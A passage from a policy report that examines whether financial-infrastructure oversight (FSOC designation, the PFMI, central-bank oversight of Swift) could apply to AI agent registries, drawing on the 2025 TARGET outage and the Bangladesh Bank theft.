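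Regulators can sometimes examine a supplier's work because a designated utility relies on it. If CHIPS outsourced work essential to its operation to a registry, CHIPS's supervisor could examine that work. This power does not extend to a service that only ordinary companies or individual banks use.

### What a new law would have to change

Congress would have to extend the definition of a utility to services that direct or authorise transactions without moving money before a general registry could be designated. The new definition could cover, for example, anyone who operates a directory or identity service that many financial institutions' agents query while they work. This wording would include a registry that agents consult live before paying, but exclude the MCP specification and any registry whose users work from their own copies.

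Congress would also have to decide which harms count toward systemic importance. If it kept the present definition, the Council could act when false registry data left banks short of cash, but not when false data caused hospitals to order the wrong drugs. A wider definition would cover the hospitals, but financial regulators would then have to judge risks they know little about. Under Title VIII, the Federal Reserve supervises any designated utility that has no other federal regulator in charge, which would be sensible for a payment directory but rather odd for a medical one.

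The ECB's authority here comes from its task under the EU treaty of promoting "the smooth operation of payment systems", which a registry of calendar tools does not obviously affect. Overseeing such a registry would probably require separate EU legislation, because the ECB could not extend its authority just by rewriting its own regulation. For services closer to payments, the ECB already has PISA, a less strict oversight framework that covers digital wallets and other services supporting electronic payments. A large AP2 credential provider might fall under PISA without any change in the law.

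### The separate power over nonbank financial companies

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, in Title I, also lets the Council place a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer or a large investment firm, under Federal Reserve supervision. This power covers companies whose financial distress or activities could threaten US financial stability, whether or not they run a payment or clearing system. It is easy to confuse with the Title VIII power because both have the same voting rule.

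To count as a nonbank financial company, a firm must generally get at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities or hold at least 85% of its assets in them. Anthropic and Microsoft would fall far short. A company that ran a large x402 facilitator along with a cryptocurrency exchange might qualify, but the Council would assess the whole company, and the facilitator could be a small part of it.

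The Council has used section 113 to designate four companies: AIG, General Electric's finance arm, Prudential and MetLife. All four had lost the designation by 2018, MetLife by winning in court. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that the Council has not designated any company this way for more than a decade.

The Council voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to propose making such designations harder. According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, the proposal would largely restore guidance from 2019 that the Council had replaced in 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official gazette, raises the bar in several ways:

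- The Council would first look at risky activities across the financial system and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a company only if that failed.
- A "threat" would mean damage to finance bad enough to inflict "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy". Under the 2023 framework, it is enough that events could substantially impair the financial system's ability to support economic activity.
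- The expected benefits of a designation would have to justify its costs, and the Council would have to assess how likely the company is to get into serious financial trouble.
- The Council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to reduce the risk before it reached a final decision.

The cost-benefit test is more demanding than it sounds. A simple version compares the yearly cost of supervision with

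expected benefit = chance of distress in a year × damage if it happens × share of the damage that supervision prevents

Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion and supervision would prevent a tenth of that loss. If the chance of distress is 1% a year, the expected benefit of supervision is $500 million a year. If the chance is 0.1%, the benefit is $50 million. Supervision that costs $100 million a year would be worthwhile only in the first case. Historical data can rarely distinguish between these two probabilities for an individual company, and for a new kind of company there is no history to use.

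Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC’s Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026), a statement from an advocacy group, warned that the proposal would erode the Council's authority over insurers, nonbank mortgage lenders and private credit firms. The concern is reasonable because the Council would have to estimate the chance of a rare failure before it could require a company to prepare for one. Without that requirement, however, the Council would impose costs on a company without having to show that they were worthwhile.

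The proposal was not final by the autumn of 2026. Public comments closed on 14 May. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the Council's 15 July meeting stated that the Council would keep working towards final guidance. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) lists votes on the budget and the minutes at the next meeting, on 29 September, but none on the guidance.

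The proposal would not change the tests for payment and clearing systems, which are in a separate part of the Council's rules. Its "activities-based approach" consists mainly of monitoring and asking other regulators to act. American Banker describes the proposal as emphasising the designation of activities over firms, which could be misread as a reference to the Title VIII power over payment activities.

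### The dispute over designation

Supporters of designation want it to close gaps between regulators. Payment and clearing businesses can grow quickly, and the agency that licensed a small firm may not have the powers or staff to supervise a huge one. Title VIII guarantees that every designated utility has a federal supervisor. It also makes operators prepare for failures, which they otherwise have little incentive to do.

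Designation can change what companies do. After the Council designated General Electric's finance arm in 2013, the company sold more than half of its assets and greatly reduced its short-term borrowing, and the Council withdrew the designation in 2016. General Electric also had commercial reasons to leave finance, so designation wasn't the only cause.

All eight designated utilities are privately owned, and designation does not give any of them a legal monopoly or let the government set their prices. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, therefore overstates its criticism when it argues that Title VIII treats private companies as public utilities and implies that competition in these services is impossible or undesirable.

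The concern about public rescue is more serious. Under the U.S. Code, the Federal Reserve may allow a designated utility to hold an account at a Federal Reserve Bank. In unusual or exigent circumstances, it may also let the utility borrow if other lenders will not provide enough credit. Customers could reasonably conclude that the government would not let such a utility fail, and might then watch its risks less closely. That belief would work against one of the Council's purposes, which is to end the expectation that government will protect a company's creditors and customers from losses.

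Customers of a central counterparty that stands behind trillions of dollars of trades would probably expect a rescue whether or not it had been designated. Designating such a firm adds only a little to that expectation, while supervision makes a rescue less likely to be needed. An account at the Federal Reserve also reduces risk, because the firm no longer has to keep all its cash at commercial banks that could fail.

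The balance is different for an agent registry. A registry has no trades to cover, and its data is easy to copy. But a government that had declared a registry essential could hardly do nothing if the companies funding the registry lost interest. The public might then pay for a service that users would otherwise have replaced.

Designation may also protect established firms from competition, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. There have been eight designated utilities since 2012, which is consistent with this worry but is weak evidence for it, because clearing houses would tend towards concentration anyway. Each new member gives the others more trades to offset. Registries lack that advantage of size, and publishers can list the same server in several of them. Heavy compliance costs could therefore create a dominant registry where the market would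 have supported several.

Designation is also hard to time. The Council designated its eight utilities almost four years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. By then, all eight were well established. The emergency procedure can speed up designation, but a utility would still need time to set up a backup data centre and train staff.

Designating early has its own problems. An authority that designated a leading MCP registry at the time of Stein's study would probably have chosen Smithery, a start-up whose customers could easily leave. Designated utilities must also notify their supervisors before making changes that could materially affect their risks. This suits a clearing house whose rules change slowly, but it could delay urgent security fixes at a young registry unless the law exempted them.

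Broad discretion over timing also raises fears of political misuse. In an SEC (2025) statement, Paul Atkins, chair of the US securities regulator, called nonbank designation "misguided from the start" and warned that an activist Council could use it to punish companies. The Council also has wide discretion under Title VIII, although Atkins was not discussing payment systems. Numerical thresholds would limit that discretion, but they can produce results like the network that becomes systemically important at €3 million a day.

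A power to collect information would avoid much of this dispute, because an authority could use it years before deciding on a designation. Title VIII already lets the Council demand information from a financial market utility if the Council has reasonable cause to think the utility is systemically important. But Title VIII doesn't give the Council this power over a registry that isn't a financial market utility, so it could only ask the operator to volunteer how many banks have agents that query the registry and how long those banks would need to switch.

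## What designated payment and clearing systems must do, and the TARGET outage of February 2025

Most of the duties of designation derive from the PFMI, which central banks and securities regulators wrote together in 2012 and national authorities put into binding rules. Several of these duties would suit an agent registry well, but they do not guarantee reliability. The euro area's main payment system was subject to them when it failed for most of a working day in February 2025.

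### The main duties in the PFMI

A payment or clearing system must have rules and contracts that courts will enforce in every country where it operates. The PFMI text, published by BIS, calls for a high degree of certainty that nobody can void or reverse what the operator does under those rules. If a court could cancel yesterday's payments because the sending bank had since gone bankrupt, any bank that had already spent the money would be short of funds.

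The operator must give high priority to safety and efficiency and explicitly support financial stability. It must document who is responsible for what, and disclose this to its owners, members and supervisors and, in general terms, to the public. Its board must manage its directors' conflicts of interest and consider everyone who relies on the system, including those who use it only through a member.

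For operational reliability, the operator needs a second site and a plan to get critical computers working again within two hours of a disruption. The plan should also let it finish the day's settlement that same day, even in extreme circumstances. The operator must test these arrangements regularly and retest its systems after significant changes. The two hours are a design target, and operators may take longer if restarting quickly would be dangerous. In 2016 CPMI-IOSCO, the two international bodies behind the PFMI, added guidance on cyberattacks. As the National Law Review explains, operators should weigh the importance of settling on time against the risk that resuming would spread an attack.

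An operator must also hold enough liquid assets, funded by equity, to cover at least six months of operating expenses. An operator that spends £20 million a year must hold at least £10 million. This money gives it time to recover from business losses or close down in an orderly way. It is separate from anything the operator holds against members' defaults.

Operators may set entry requirements, but these must be objective, public and based on risk. Operators must also know which indirect users, who connect through a member, are large enough to cause trouble. An operator must identify the risks of linking to another system before it does so, and manage them for as long as the link lasts.

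Operators must disclose their rules, fees and basic data on how much they process. They must also use, or at least accommodate, internationally accepted communication standards. For example, T2, the euro system for large payments, uses a message format called ISO 20022. This duty applies to the operator and does not place the standard itself under supervision. By analogy, a supervisor could require a designated registry to support MCP without supervising MCP.

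### How a clearing house prepares for a member's failure

A clearing house that guarantees trades has further duties, because it loses money if a member fails. It collects each day's losses from members in cash. It also holds margin, which is collateral against what it could lose between a member's last payment and the moment it has closed out that member's trades. The margin must cover this loss at least 99% of the time. For the remaining cases, the clearing house tests what would happen in extreme but plausible markets. Suppose it has three members:

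| Member | Margin held | Loss in an extreme market | Loss beyond margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £40 million | £100 million | £60 million |
| B | £30 million | £65 million | £35 million |
| C | £25 million | £45 million | £20 million |

Under the PFMI, an ordinary clearing house needs enough additional resources to survive the worst single failure, which here means £60 million. One that handles more complex products or is systemically important in several jurisdictions needs enough to survive the worst two together, which here means £95 million.

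Suppose this clearing house has a default fund of £95 million, of which A contributed £10 million. A fails, and closing its trades costs £85 million. The clearing house takes £40 million from A's margin, £10 million from A's share of the fund and £35 million from the other members' shares. Many clearing houses would also use some of their own capital before using the other members' money. The fund falls to £50 million, and the rules must set out in advance how to refill it and who pays if a loss exceeds the whole fund.

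### Ten hours without TARGET

The ECB and the euro area's national central banks run TARGET, a group of payment and settlement services. T2 settles large and urgent payments, T2S settles securities trades, and TIPS settles instant payments. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts T2's average traffic at 431,067 euro payments a day, worth €1.93 trillion. That daily value is nearly 200 times the threshold for a systemically important system, and it adds up to the euro area's annual output about every eight days.

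On Thursday 27 February 2025, a critical part of the storage system failed, and so did the mechanism that should have taken over from it. The vendor called this combination unprecedented. TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025), a reconstruction by Reuters reporters, gives the following timeline:

| Frankfurt time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after 08:00 | T2S stops |
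| About 10:00 | T2 stops |
| 11:30 | Crisis managers open an emergency channel for critical payments |
| Afternoon | Technicians trace the fault to a piece of hardware |
| Shortly before 16:00 | Staff start moving transactions to the backup |
| 17:15 | The move is complete |
| 18:00 | Settlement resumes |
| Midnight | The delayed settlement day ends |

According to the ECB's annual report, the outage lasted about 10 hours for T2 and 8 for T2S, but this timeline implies the reverse. Either way, the central banks missed the two-hour target by several hours.

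They missed it mainly because technicians first suspected the database that T2 and T2S share. If the database had been corrupt, switching to the backup would have copied the error there. Staff therefore searched the transactions for a mistake that did not exist, while both systems stayed down. The ECB acknowledged the wrong diagnosis the next day, according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025), and it had already ruled out an attack. Once staff began the move to the backup, settlement resumed in a little over two hours, close to the target. Most of the day went on finding the cause and deciding to switch.

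The emergency channel helped little. Participants had to enter each payment by hand, so it carried only a few dozen of the hundreds of thousands of transactions that T2 and T2S handle in a day. The central banks reserved it for payments whose delay could disrupt other markets, such as foreign exchange settlement and margin calls. They had also activated it during a two-hour incident in August 2024, but the ECB reported at the time that T2 recovered before anyone had to settle a payment there.

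Because T2 and T2S failed at the same time, banks also found it harder to move securities they wanted to use as collateral. The central banks had earlier merged the two systems onto a single platform, which has advantages in normal times but gave payments and securities settlement a common point of failure. TIPS was only partly disrupted, for about an hour.

The outage delayed welfare payments to more than 15,000 people in Greece, mostly elderly and poor, and salaries and pensions for a large number of people in Austria. One Dutch broker told Reuters that clients had been charged interest on loans that never reached them. Some trades also failed to settle. The buyer or seller at fault normally pays a cash penalty, but national regulators did not expect securities depositories to impose penalties for failures on 27 and 28 February, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA statement on treatment of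 settlement fails following incident* (2025).

The outage could have done much more damage a day later, on Friday, which was the end of the month and payday for many public-sector workers and pensioners. Alistair Milne, a finance professor at Loughborough University, told Reuters that if the outage had continued, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that had not arrived. Banks that did so would have taken on credit risk because of a technical failure.

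T2's technical availability for 2025 was nevertheless 99.8%, above its target of 99.7%. The ECB measures availability over about 16 hours on each of 255 business days, so the target permits roughly 12 hours of downtime a year. Spread evenly, that would be about three minutes a day, which hardly anyone would notice, but a single ten-hour outage can also meet the target while delaying thousands of salaries. A supervisor of agent registries should therefore limit the length of any single outage as well as the yearly total.

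### What the review changed, and why oversight did not prevent the outage

The operator replaced the broken part immediately. The vendor then issued updates to fix the weakness, and the operator improved its monitoring. The ECB's Executive Board ordered a review, which produced 20 actions on technical monitoring, business continuity, decision-making and communication. The central banks had carried out most of them by the last quarter of 2025. The few remaining actions, such as market consultations and discussions about testing, were less urgent.

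TARGET had been reviewed before. It had technical problems five times in 2020, one of which stopped payments for 11 hours. Euronews (2021) reported that the consultancy Deloitte found six major issues in how the ECB ran the system, especially in how it made changes and handled crises. BTW Media counts 155 remedial actions after that review, of which only one was outstanding by July 2025. The ECB had recently finished its overhaul when the storage system failed.

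The outage does not show that oversight is useless. T2's predecessor was available 99.46% of the time in 2020. The ECB then reported full availability for three years and 99.97% for 2024. Nobody knows how many outages the system would have had without the reforms, and the hardware failure was different from the weaknesses Deloitte had emphasised. But the slow response is harder to excuse, because crisis handling was one of those weaknesses.

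The failures since then are more troubling. On 24 November 2025, another major incident delayed the start of T2's next business day by more than three and a half hours. In The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026), an ECB spokesperson attributed two short outages, on 29 June and 6 July 2026, to the same software update. The second lasted about 40 minutes, well within two hours, but the recurrence suggests that the operator still has trouble controlling changes five years after Deloitte's report.

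TARGET is an unusual test of supervision because the central banks that run it also oversee it, whereas a private clearing house answers to an outside authority. The Bundesbank's *TARGET Services Annual Reports* page notes that the Eurosystem's own payment overseers, led by the ECB, prepared the latest assessment of T2's compliance with the principles. Paul Harris, a London lawyer, told Reuters that participants would probably find it harder to get compensation from a central bank than from a private firm, and that he saw nothing like the accountability commercial banks face after an outage.

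The outage is therefore better evidence about the rules than about independent supervision. It suggests that even a well-funded operator with backups and detailed standards will sometimes fail. The rules are still useful if they shorten failures and require the operator to find the cause. The ECB also published much more about this failure than most operators in the agent layer publish about theirs.

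### Which duties would suit an agent registry

The duties fall into three groups when applied to a registry that somebody operates. None applies to a written protocol, because it has no service to restore or members to admit.

| Group | Duty | What it would mean for a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers with small changes | Recovery time | Restore service and remove false entries within set times |
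| | Incident reporting | Tell an authority about serious failures and flaws |
| | Change control | Test updates, release them in stages and keep a way back |
| | Governance | Name a responsible board and manage conflicts of interest |
| | Reserves and disclosure | Hold six months of costs, and publish outages and usage |
| Needs redesign | Access | Set separate rules for publishers, users and those who copy the data |
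| | Links | Assess important dependencies instead of every connection |
| Has nothing to apply to | Margin and default fund | The registry has no exposure to its users' debts |

#### Recovery, reporting and change control

A two-hour recovery target is more valuable when hosts query the registry live than when they keep local copies. In the earlier exposure example, each agent lost an average of four working hours in a long outage if hosts queried the registry live, and six minutes if they used local copies. Recovery within two hours would cut these averages to 48 minutes and just over one minute. A supervisor could reasonably require this target for a registry that hosts query live, but it would waste money where they keep local copies.

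A registry also needs a time limit for correcting false information, which can do more harm than an outage. Suppose an attacker changes a hotel's payment address in a registry that marketplaces copy every hour. If the operator takes two hours to remove the false entry, some marketplaces may keep it for up to another hour. The limit should therefore run until the correction has reached the main copies. Restarting quickly from a backup could also be a mistake, because the backup may contain the same false entry. TARGET's crisis managers had the same worry about their database, although it was unfounded.

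The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms' technology, is a good model for incident reporting. A firm must send a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first, and a final report giving the cause within a month after that. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. Failures at third parties such as suppliers caused 29% of them.

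Every affected firm reports separately, so one failure can produce dozens of reports. This inflates the total but helps supervisors find shared weaknesses. The TARGET outage, for example, appeared as a spike in the February figures. If thirty banks reported trouble on the same morning and all named the same agent registry, an authority would learn of a dependency that none of the banks could have seen alone. The first year's data were rough, with some firms entering dates where the form asked how much money they had recovered.

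On 13 June 2025, GitGuardian showed Smithery a flaw that exposed the registry's master credential, but it did not publish the flaw until October. If DORA's deadlines had applied to Smithery and the company had treated the flaw as a major incident, an authority would have received a first report by 14 June and an explanation of the cause by mid-July. However, DORA defines an incident as an event that has already had an adverse impact, and nobody is known to have exploited this flaw. A rule for registries should therefore also cover serious vulnerabilities that could expose many customers at once.

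Change control matters at least as much for agent registries as for TARGET, because their software is younger and changes more often. T2 normally has a major release in June and a minor one in November, and its users help decide what goes into them. A registry could not wait months to fix a security hole, but it could release routine updates to a small share of users first, watch for errors, and keep the previous version ready. Urgent fixes could skip this staged release as long as somebody tested them afterwards. The maintainers of MCP's code libraries could do the same, but a supervisor of registries could not require them to.

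#### Governance, and how the AAIF measures up

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which houses MCP, would meet some of the PFMI's governance duties but fail others. It is fairly open. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, writes that anyone can watch its technical committee's meetings, which it also records, and that members of all levels can join its working groups, including one on governance, risk and regulatory alignment. Nalley chairs the governing board and is a director at Amazon Web Services. Clearing houses also have members' representatives on their boards, so this would not breach the PFMI by itself, but the PFMI require procedures for such conflicts, and Bucknall and colleagues found no comparable policy in the foundation's charter. The board must also consider users' interests, but a company that only uses agents is guaranteed a voice only if it holds one of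 the eight platinum seats. The biggest problem is that responsibility for the official registry is split between its working group, MCP's lead maintainers, LF Projects and the foundation, which OpenAI describes as a directed fund under the Linux Foundation. If the registry published false payment details, a supervisor would struggle to tell which board was responsible.

#### Access and links

A payment system has a known list of members. At the end of 2025, T2 had 951 direct participants, through which payments could reach more than 39,000 addresses worldwide. Its operator can check whether a bank's computers are reliable before letting it connect. An open agent registry, by contrast, accepts any publisher who proves control of a name, which is much of its value to small developers.

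The PFMI's access rule mainly protects applicants from unfair exclusion. That is a risk with registries too, because a company that competes with a registry's sponsors could lose its customers if the operator removed it. But ClawHub, the marketplace that filled with malicious skills, had the opposite problem of letting in almost anyone. A registry could address both problems with two levels of listing. Any publisher could appear at the basic level, while those whose tools move money or read medical records would have to pass an identity check and a security test. The operator would publish the criteria and give anyone it refused or removed its reasons and a right of appeal. It would still need the power to suspend a dangerous entry before hearing the appeal.

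Those who copy a registry's data resemble the banks that give other banks access to T2. A marketplace that serves a million agents from its own copy is a very important participant, but the registry's operator may not know that it exists. The operator could ask large marketplaces to identify themselves and to accept urgent corrections between hourly copies. Making this a condition of seeing the data would close a registry that is now public.

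The rule on links needs a similar change. T2 settles for 69 other systems, including 14 central counterparties, so its operator can examine each one. An agent may find a new server and call it within seconds, so no registry operator could assess every connection in advance. But it could assess the few dependencies whose failure would affect most of its users. For the official MCP registry, these include GitHub, the domain name system and the package stores. For Smithery, they included its cloud supplier, Fly.io.

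#### Margin, default funds and final settlement

If a company listed in a registry goes bankrupt, the registry loses a listing and perhaps a small fee. There is no loss to estimate at 99% confidence, so requiring a default fund would tie up money for no purpose.

This would change if the operator made financial promises. Suppose a registry guaranteed up to $10,000 to anyone who paid an impostor listed as a verified merchant. If one stolen signing key could let impostors deceive 5,000 buyers before the operator noticed, the operator would need access to $50 million. Insurance might be a better source of that money than a fund that every publisher pays into. A large x402 facilitator that held customers' money or settled on credit would have the kind of exposure that the PFMI are meant to control.

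Applying the PFMI's rule on final settlement to registry entries would be harmful. The rule exists so that banks know nobody can take back a completed payment, but registry users need the operator to be able to withdraw a false entry at any time.

### Could a nonprofit afford it?

The six-month reserve would probably not be the main difficulty. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but disclosed reserves and retained earnings also qualify as equity under the PFMI. The Agentic AI Foundation charges platinum members at least $350,000 a year and gold members at least $200,000. At those rates, its eight platinum members and the 18 new gold members that Nalley names would pay at least $6.4 million a year, not counting dozens of smaller members. If the registry cost $2 million a year to run, the reserve would be $1 million, which the foundation could build up over a few years.

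Staff would be a larger and permanent expense. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes at least four people working 40 hours each, and about five after allowing for holidays and illness. At an assumed $200,000 a year per person, five people would cost $1 million a year. Having engineers on call overnight would be cheaper, but a project cannot oblige volunteers to be on call. The operator would also have to pay for a second site, audits and someone to deal with the supervisor.

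TARGET's operators recover most of these costs from the banks that use it. T2 covered its running costs in 2025 with about €1 million to spare, and the central banks also aim to recover its investment costs by 2033. Public agent registries are often free to use, so their operators have no similar income. The fairest solution would be to charge the large companies whose products depend on a registry and leave it free for everyone else. Such companies already pay most of the AAIF's dues, and the cost would be trivial for Google or Microsoft.

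A small open-source marketplace could not meet these requirements. Its maintainers might close the hosted service and publish only the code and data for others to run. This would remove the one operator that an authority could supervise and leave users with dozens of copies of varying quality. The expensive duties therefore make sense only for a registry that many important users query live and cannot quickly replace. Smaller registries could still report serious incidents and name a responsible person at little cost.

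More reliability is not always worth the money, even for an important registry. "A payment system that never fails may not be buildable," Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution told Reuters after the TARGET outage, adding that one might cost more than tolerating a few hours of delay. Registries often have a cheaper alternative, because their users can keep local copies of the entries they need, whereas a bank cannot protect itself from a T2 outage by keeping a copy of T2. Before asking a registry's operator to build a second site, a supervisor could therefore ask the banks and hospitals it already regulates to show once a year that their agents can work for a day without the registry.

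## Swift: a messaging network overseen by central banks

Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries banks' financial instructions but never holds their money. Central banks have overseen it since the late 1990s because systemically important payment systems came to depend on it, even though it is not itself a payment or settlement system. This makes Swift the closest financial parallel to the agent interoperability layer.

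### How Swift carries an instruction

Suppose a bank in Manchester keeps a euro account at a bank in Lisbon and wants to pay a hotel €50,000 from it. Staff at the Manchester bank enter the payment on the bank's own computers, and the software sends a message in a standard format over Swift's network. Swift checks the format and the sender's credentials, then delivers the message. The Lisbon bank takes €50,000 from the Manchester bank's account and credits the hotel. Swift can confirm which bank's connection the message came from, but not who was using that bank's computers.

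The National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024) puts Swift's traffic in 2023 at 11.9 billion messages, or 47.6 million a day, from about 11,800 users in more than 200 countries. Half of the traffic on its main service concerned securities and 45% payments. Swift's general counsel told a Belgian parliamentary committee that the network transfers the equivalent of the world's annual output about every three days, according to the committee's report, *Verslag van de eerste lezing* (Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, 2025).

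Swift's customers include T2, CLS and the securities depository Euroclear. If Swift failed, these systems would still have their accounts and records, but many banks would have no easy way to tell them what to pay or deliver. One company's outage could therefore disrupt several systemically important systems on the same day.

Swift is a cooperative owned by 2,335 of its users. It reallocates shares every three years according to how much each shareholder pays for its network services, and a country's use of the network determines how many directors it can have. Influence at the Agentic AI Foundation depends on which companies hold the eight platinum memberships, regardless of how much they use MCP.

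### Who oversees Swift

The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight because Swift has its headquarters in La Hulpe, near Brussels. A team there follows the company daily. The other central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, take part too, as does the ECB. They work through four groups:

- A technical group does the fieldwork.
- A senior oversight group sets the strategy and decides what to recommend.
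- An executive group takes the recommendations to Swift's board and managers.
- A wider forum, set up in 2012, adds central banks from other major economies, such as China, India and Brazil. It discusses priorities and conclusions but does not decide them.

Swift gives the overseers board papers, security audits, incident reports and reviews of what went wrong, and helps them find relevant internal documents. They can also visit, and in 2023 they spent a week examining how Swift manages its suppliers. They interviewed staff from several departments and gave the company a list of improvements to follow up in 2024. No authority has comparable access to Smithery or the official MCP registry.

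For more than 25 years, the overseers had no legal power to make Swift act on their recommendations. They relied on moral suasion, under a protocol between Swift and the National Bank of Belgium and separate memoranda among the central banks. The overseers did not license Swift, and Swift remained responsible for its own security.

Persuasion probably worked better with Swift than it would elsewhere. The banks that own Swift answer to public authorities, often the same central banks that oversee Swift, so its directors find the overseers' recommendations hard to ignore. Most of the companies that control the Agentic AI Foundation have no such relationship with a central bank, so a central bank's recommendations would carry less weight with them.

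### The five expectations and annex F of the PFMI

In 2007 the overseers wrote five high-level expectations for Swift. Annex F of the PFMI applies them to any critical service provider, meaning a supplier whose service is essential to a payment or clearing system. The table's second column gives examples of what overseers examined at Swift in 2023, and the third suggests what they might ask of an agent registry.

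| Expectation | At Swift in 2023 | At an agent registry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and management | Swift's overall risk profile and audit findings | Which suppliers could take the registry down |
| Information security | Results of simulated attacks | Why one stolen credential could open every hosted server |
| Reliability and resilience | Handling of incidents and software changes | How quickly the operator removes false entries |
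| Technology planning | Plans for new technology and products | How the registry will handle new protocol versions |
| Communication with users | Helping users to become more resilient | How users learn that a listed package is malicious |

The last expectation is more important than it may seem. Nobody had a list of the people who had installed the fake Postmark server, so nobody could warn them directly. Swift has a centre that sends its users details of new threats, and the overseers review how promptly and thoroughly it does so.

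Annex F lets a payment system's overseers set expectations for its critical suppliers, but it is not law. Under the Eurosystem's policy, described in the ECB's *Critical service providers*, each system is still fully responsible for any activity crucial to its operation and must ensure that its suppliers meet the standards. A supplier can therefore face pressure from both its customer and its customer's overseer.

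This is the lightest existing form of oversight that could apply to agents. If CLS began to use agents that looked up banks' payment details in a commercial registry, CLS's overseers could ask the registry's operator to meet the five expectations without waiting for a new statute. But annex F applies only if a market infrastructure depends on the supplier. It would not cover a registry that served a thousand hospitals and no clearing house, or one that many banks used only for their own business. Newer statutory powers over technology suppliers in the United Kingdom and the EU are based on the dependence of financial firms more generally.

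### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In early 2016, attackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and obtained the credentials its staff used to send Swift messages. On the night of 4 February, they sent 35 messages to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asking it to pay out $951 million from Bangladesh Bank's account there.

| Instructions | Amount | What happened |
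|---|---|---|
| 30 | $850 million | The New York Fed did not pay |
| 1 | $20 million | A bank on the way to Sri Lanka queried a misspelt name, and Bangladesh Bank got the money back |
| 4 | $81 million | The money reached accounts in Manila, and most of it disappeared through casinos |

Bangladesh Bank recovered about $15 million of the $81 million later that year. It could have lost much more. Some of the 30 unpaid instructions caught the New York Fed's attention only because the Manila bank branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a ship on a sanctions list.

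The attackers had installed malware that deleted records of the transfers from the bank's Swift software and disabled the printer that produced paper confirmations. They had also chosen a Thursday night, just before the weekend in Bangladesh. By the time staff there understood what had happened, it was the weekend in New York, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines.

Swift's network worked as designed throughout, delivering correctly formatted messages sent with valid credentials from Bangladesh Bank's connection. The weak point was the bank's computer connected to Swift. An agent payment can fail in the same way, since a prompt injection that takes over a shopping agent produces purchases with valid AP2 mandates.

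### The Customer Security Programme

Swift first responded that its network was intact and that users were responsible for securing their own systems, much as Anthropic later answered OX Security about MCP configurations. But within months Swift also launched the Customer Security Programme, which sets security requirements for the computers that users connect to the network.

Some of the programme's controls are mandatory and others advisory. Each user must attest every year to whether it meets the mandatory ones. Swift revises the list annually, with comments from the overseers, and can make an advisory control mandatory. For 2024 it did this with a control on outsourced critical activities, because more users were moving their systems to outside suppliers and the cloud.

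Self-attestation can be unreliable because a careless bank may also be careless in filling out the form. Swift has therefore required an independent assessment since mid-2021, although the user's own audit or compliance department can carry it out. About half of the users assessed in 2023 chose an internal assessor. Swift found that the quality of assessors' work varied, and in 2023 it began certifying assessors.

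The evidence that the programme works is encouraging but limited. The National Bank of Belgium wrote in 2024 that Swift had received no report of a customer incident involving a fraudulent message over its network since the beginning of 2021. That claim comes from Swift and depends on customers noticing thefts and reporting them. There is also no comparison group to separate the programme's effect from other changes. Banks were improving their security for other reasons, and the North Korean hackers whom US prosecutors blame for the Bangladesh theft have since found cryptocurrency exchanges easier to rob. The run without incidents also began several months before independent assessments became compulsory, so that requirement cannot explain how it started.

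At the end of 2023, 86% of customers had a valid attestation, leaving about 1,650 without one. These were probably small users, since senders with independently assessed attestations accounted for 99% of traffic. But the remaining 1% amounts to about 476,000 messages a day, and the attackers in Bangladesh needed only 35. Traffic is therefore a poor measure of how well the programme protects the network, because a thief can pick the weakest user.

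Swift also lets bank supervisors see the attestations of the firms they supervise. In principle, this gives the programme some force, because a supervisor can order a bank to fix a problem and Swift cannot. But supervisors' use of the data fell short of the overseers' expectations. Some countries have several supervisory authorities, and Swift had trouble identifying the right ones and connecting them. Anyone who proposes a similar scheme for agents should not assume that authorities will read the data just because they have access to it.

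### Belgium's law on financial messaging

The overseers had last done a major review of their arrangement in 2005, and by 2024 they wanted a legal backstop. In Financial Forum, Nikolaï Boeckx, the National Bank of Belgium's head of Swift oversight, explained that newer rules on cyber resilience did not directly apply to Swift because it was neither a bank nor a market infrastructure. The overseers wanted to write several of these expectations into law while keeping their cooperative way of working. Vincent Versluys, an IT risk analyst at the bank, added in an article with Goret and de Guzman (2025) that Swift was adopting more off-the-shelf technology and expanding into services where it faced competitors, and that the geopolitical environment was changing.

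The bill's explanatory memorandum (Van den Heuvel 2024, *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten*) argues that voluntary oversight had reached its limits for some market infrastructures, but it does not name Swift as one of them. Members of the parliamentary committee noticed this omission, and one asked what the problem at Swift was. Swift's general counsel replied that the existing oversight was effective and that the bill was not a reaction to recent events. The law is therefore weak evidence that voluntary oversight of Swift had failed. A better argument for it is that an overseer should have binding powers before it needs them, since parliament could hardly pass a law during an outage.

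Parliament passed the law in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025), a messaging provider established in Belgium qualifies as systemically important if it has handled an average of at least a billion financial messages a year over the previous three years. Swift handles nearly 12 times that threshold and is the only company the law currently affects. The central bank must give a provider at least six months' notice before the designation takes effect.

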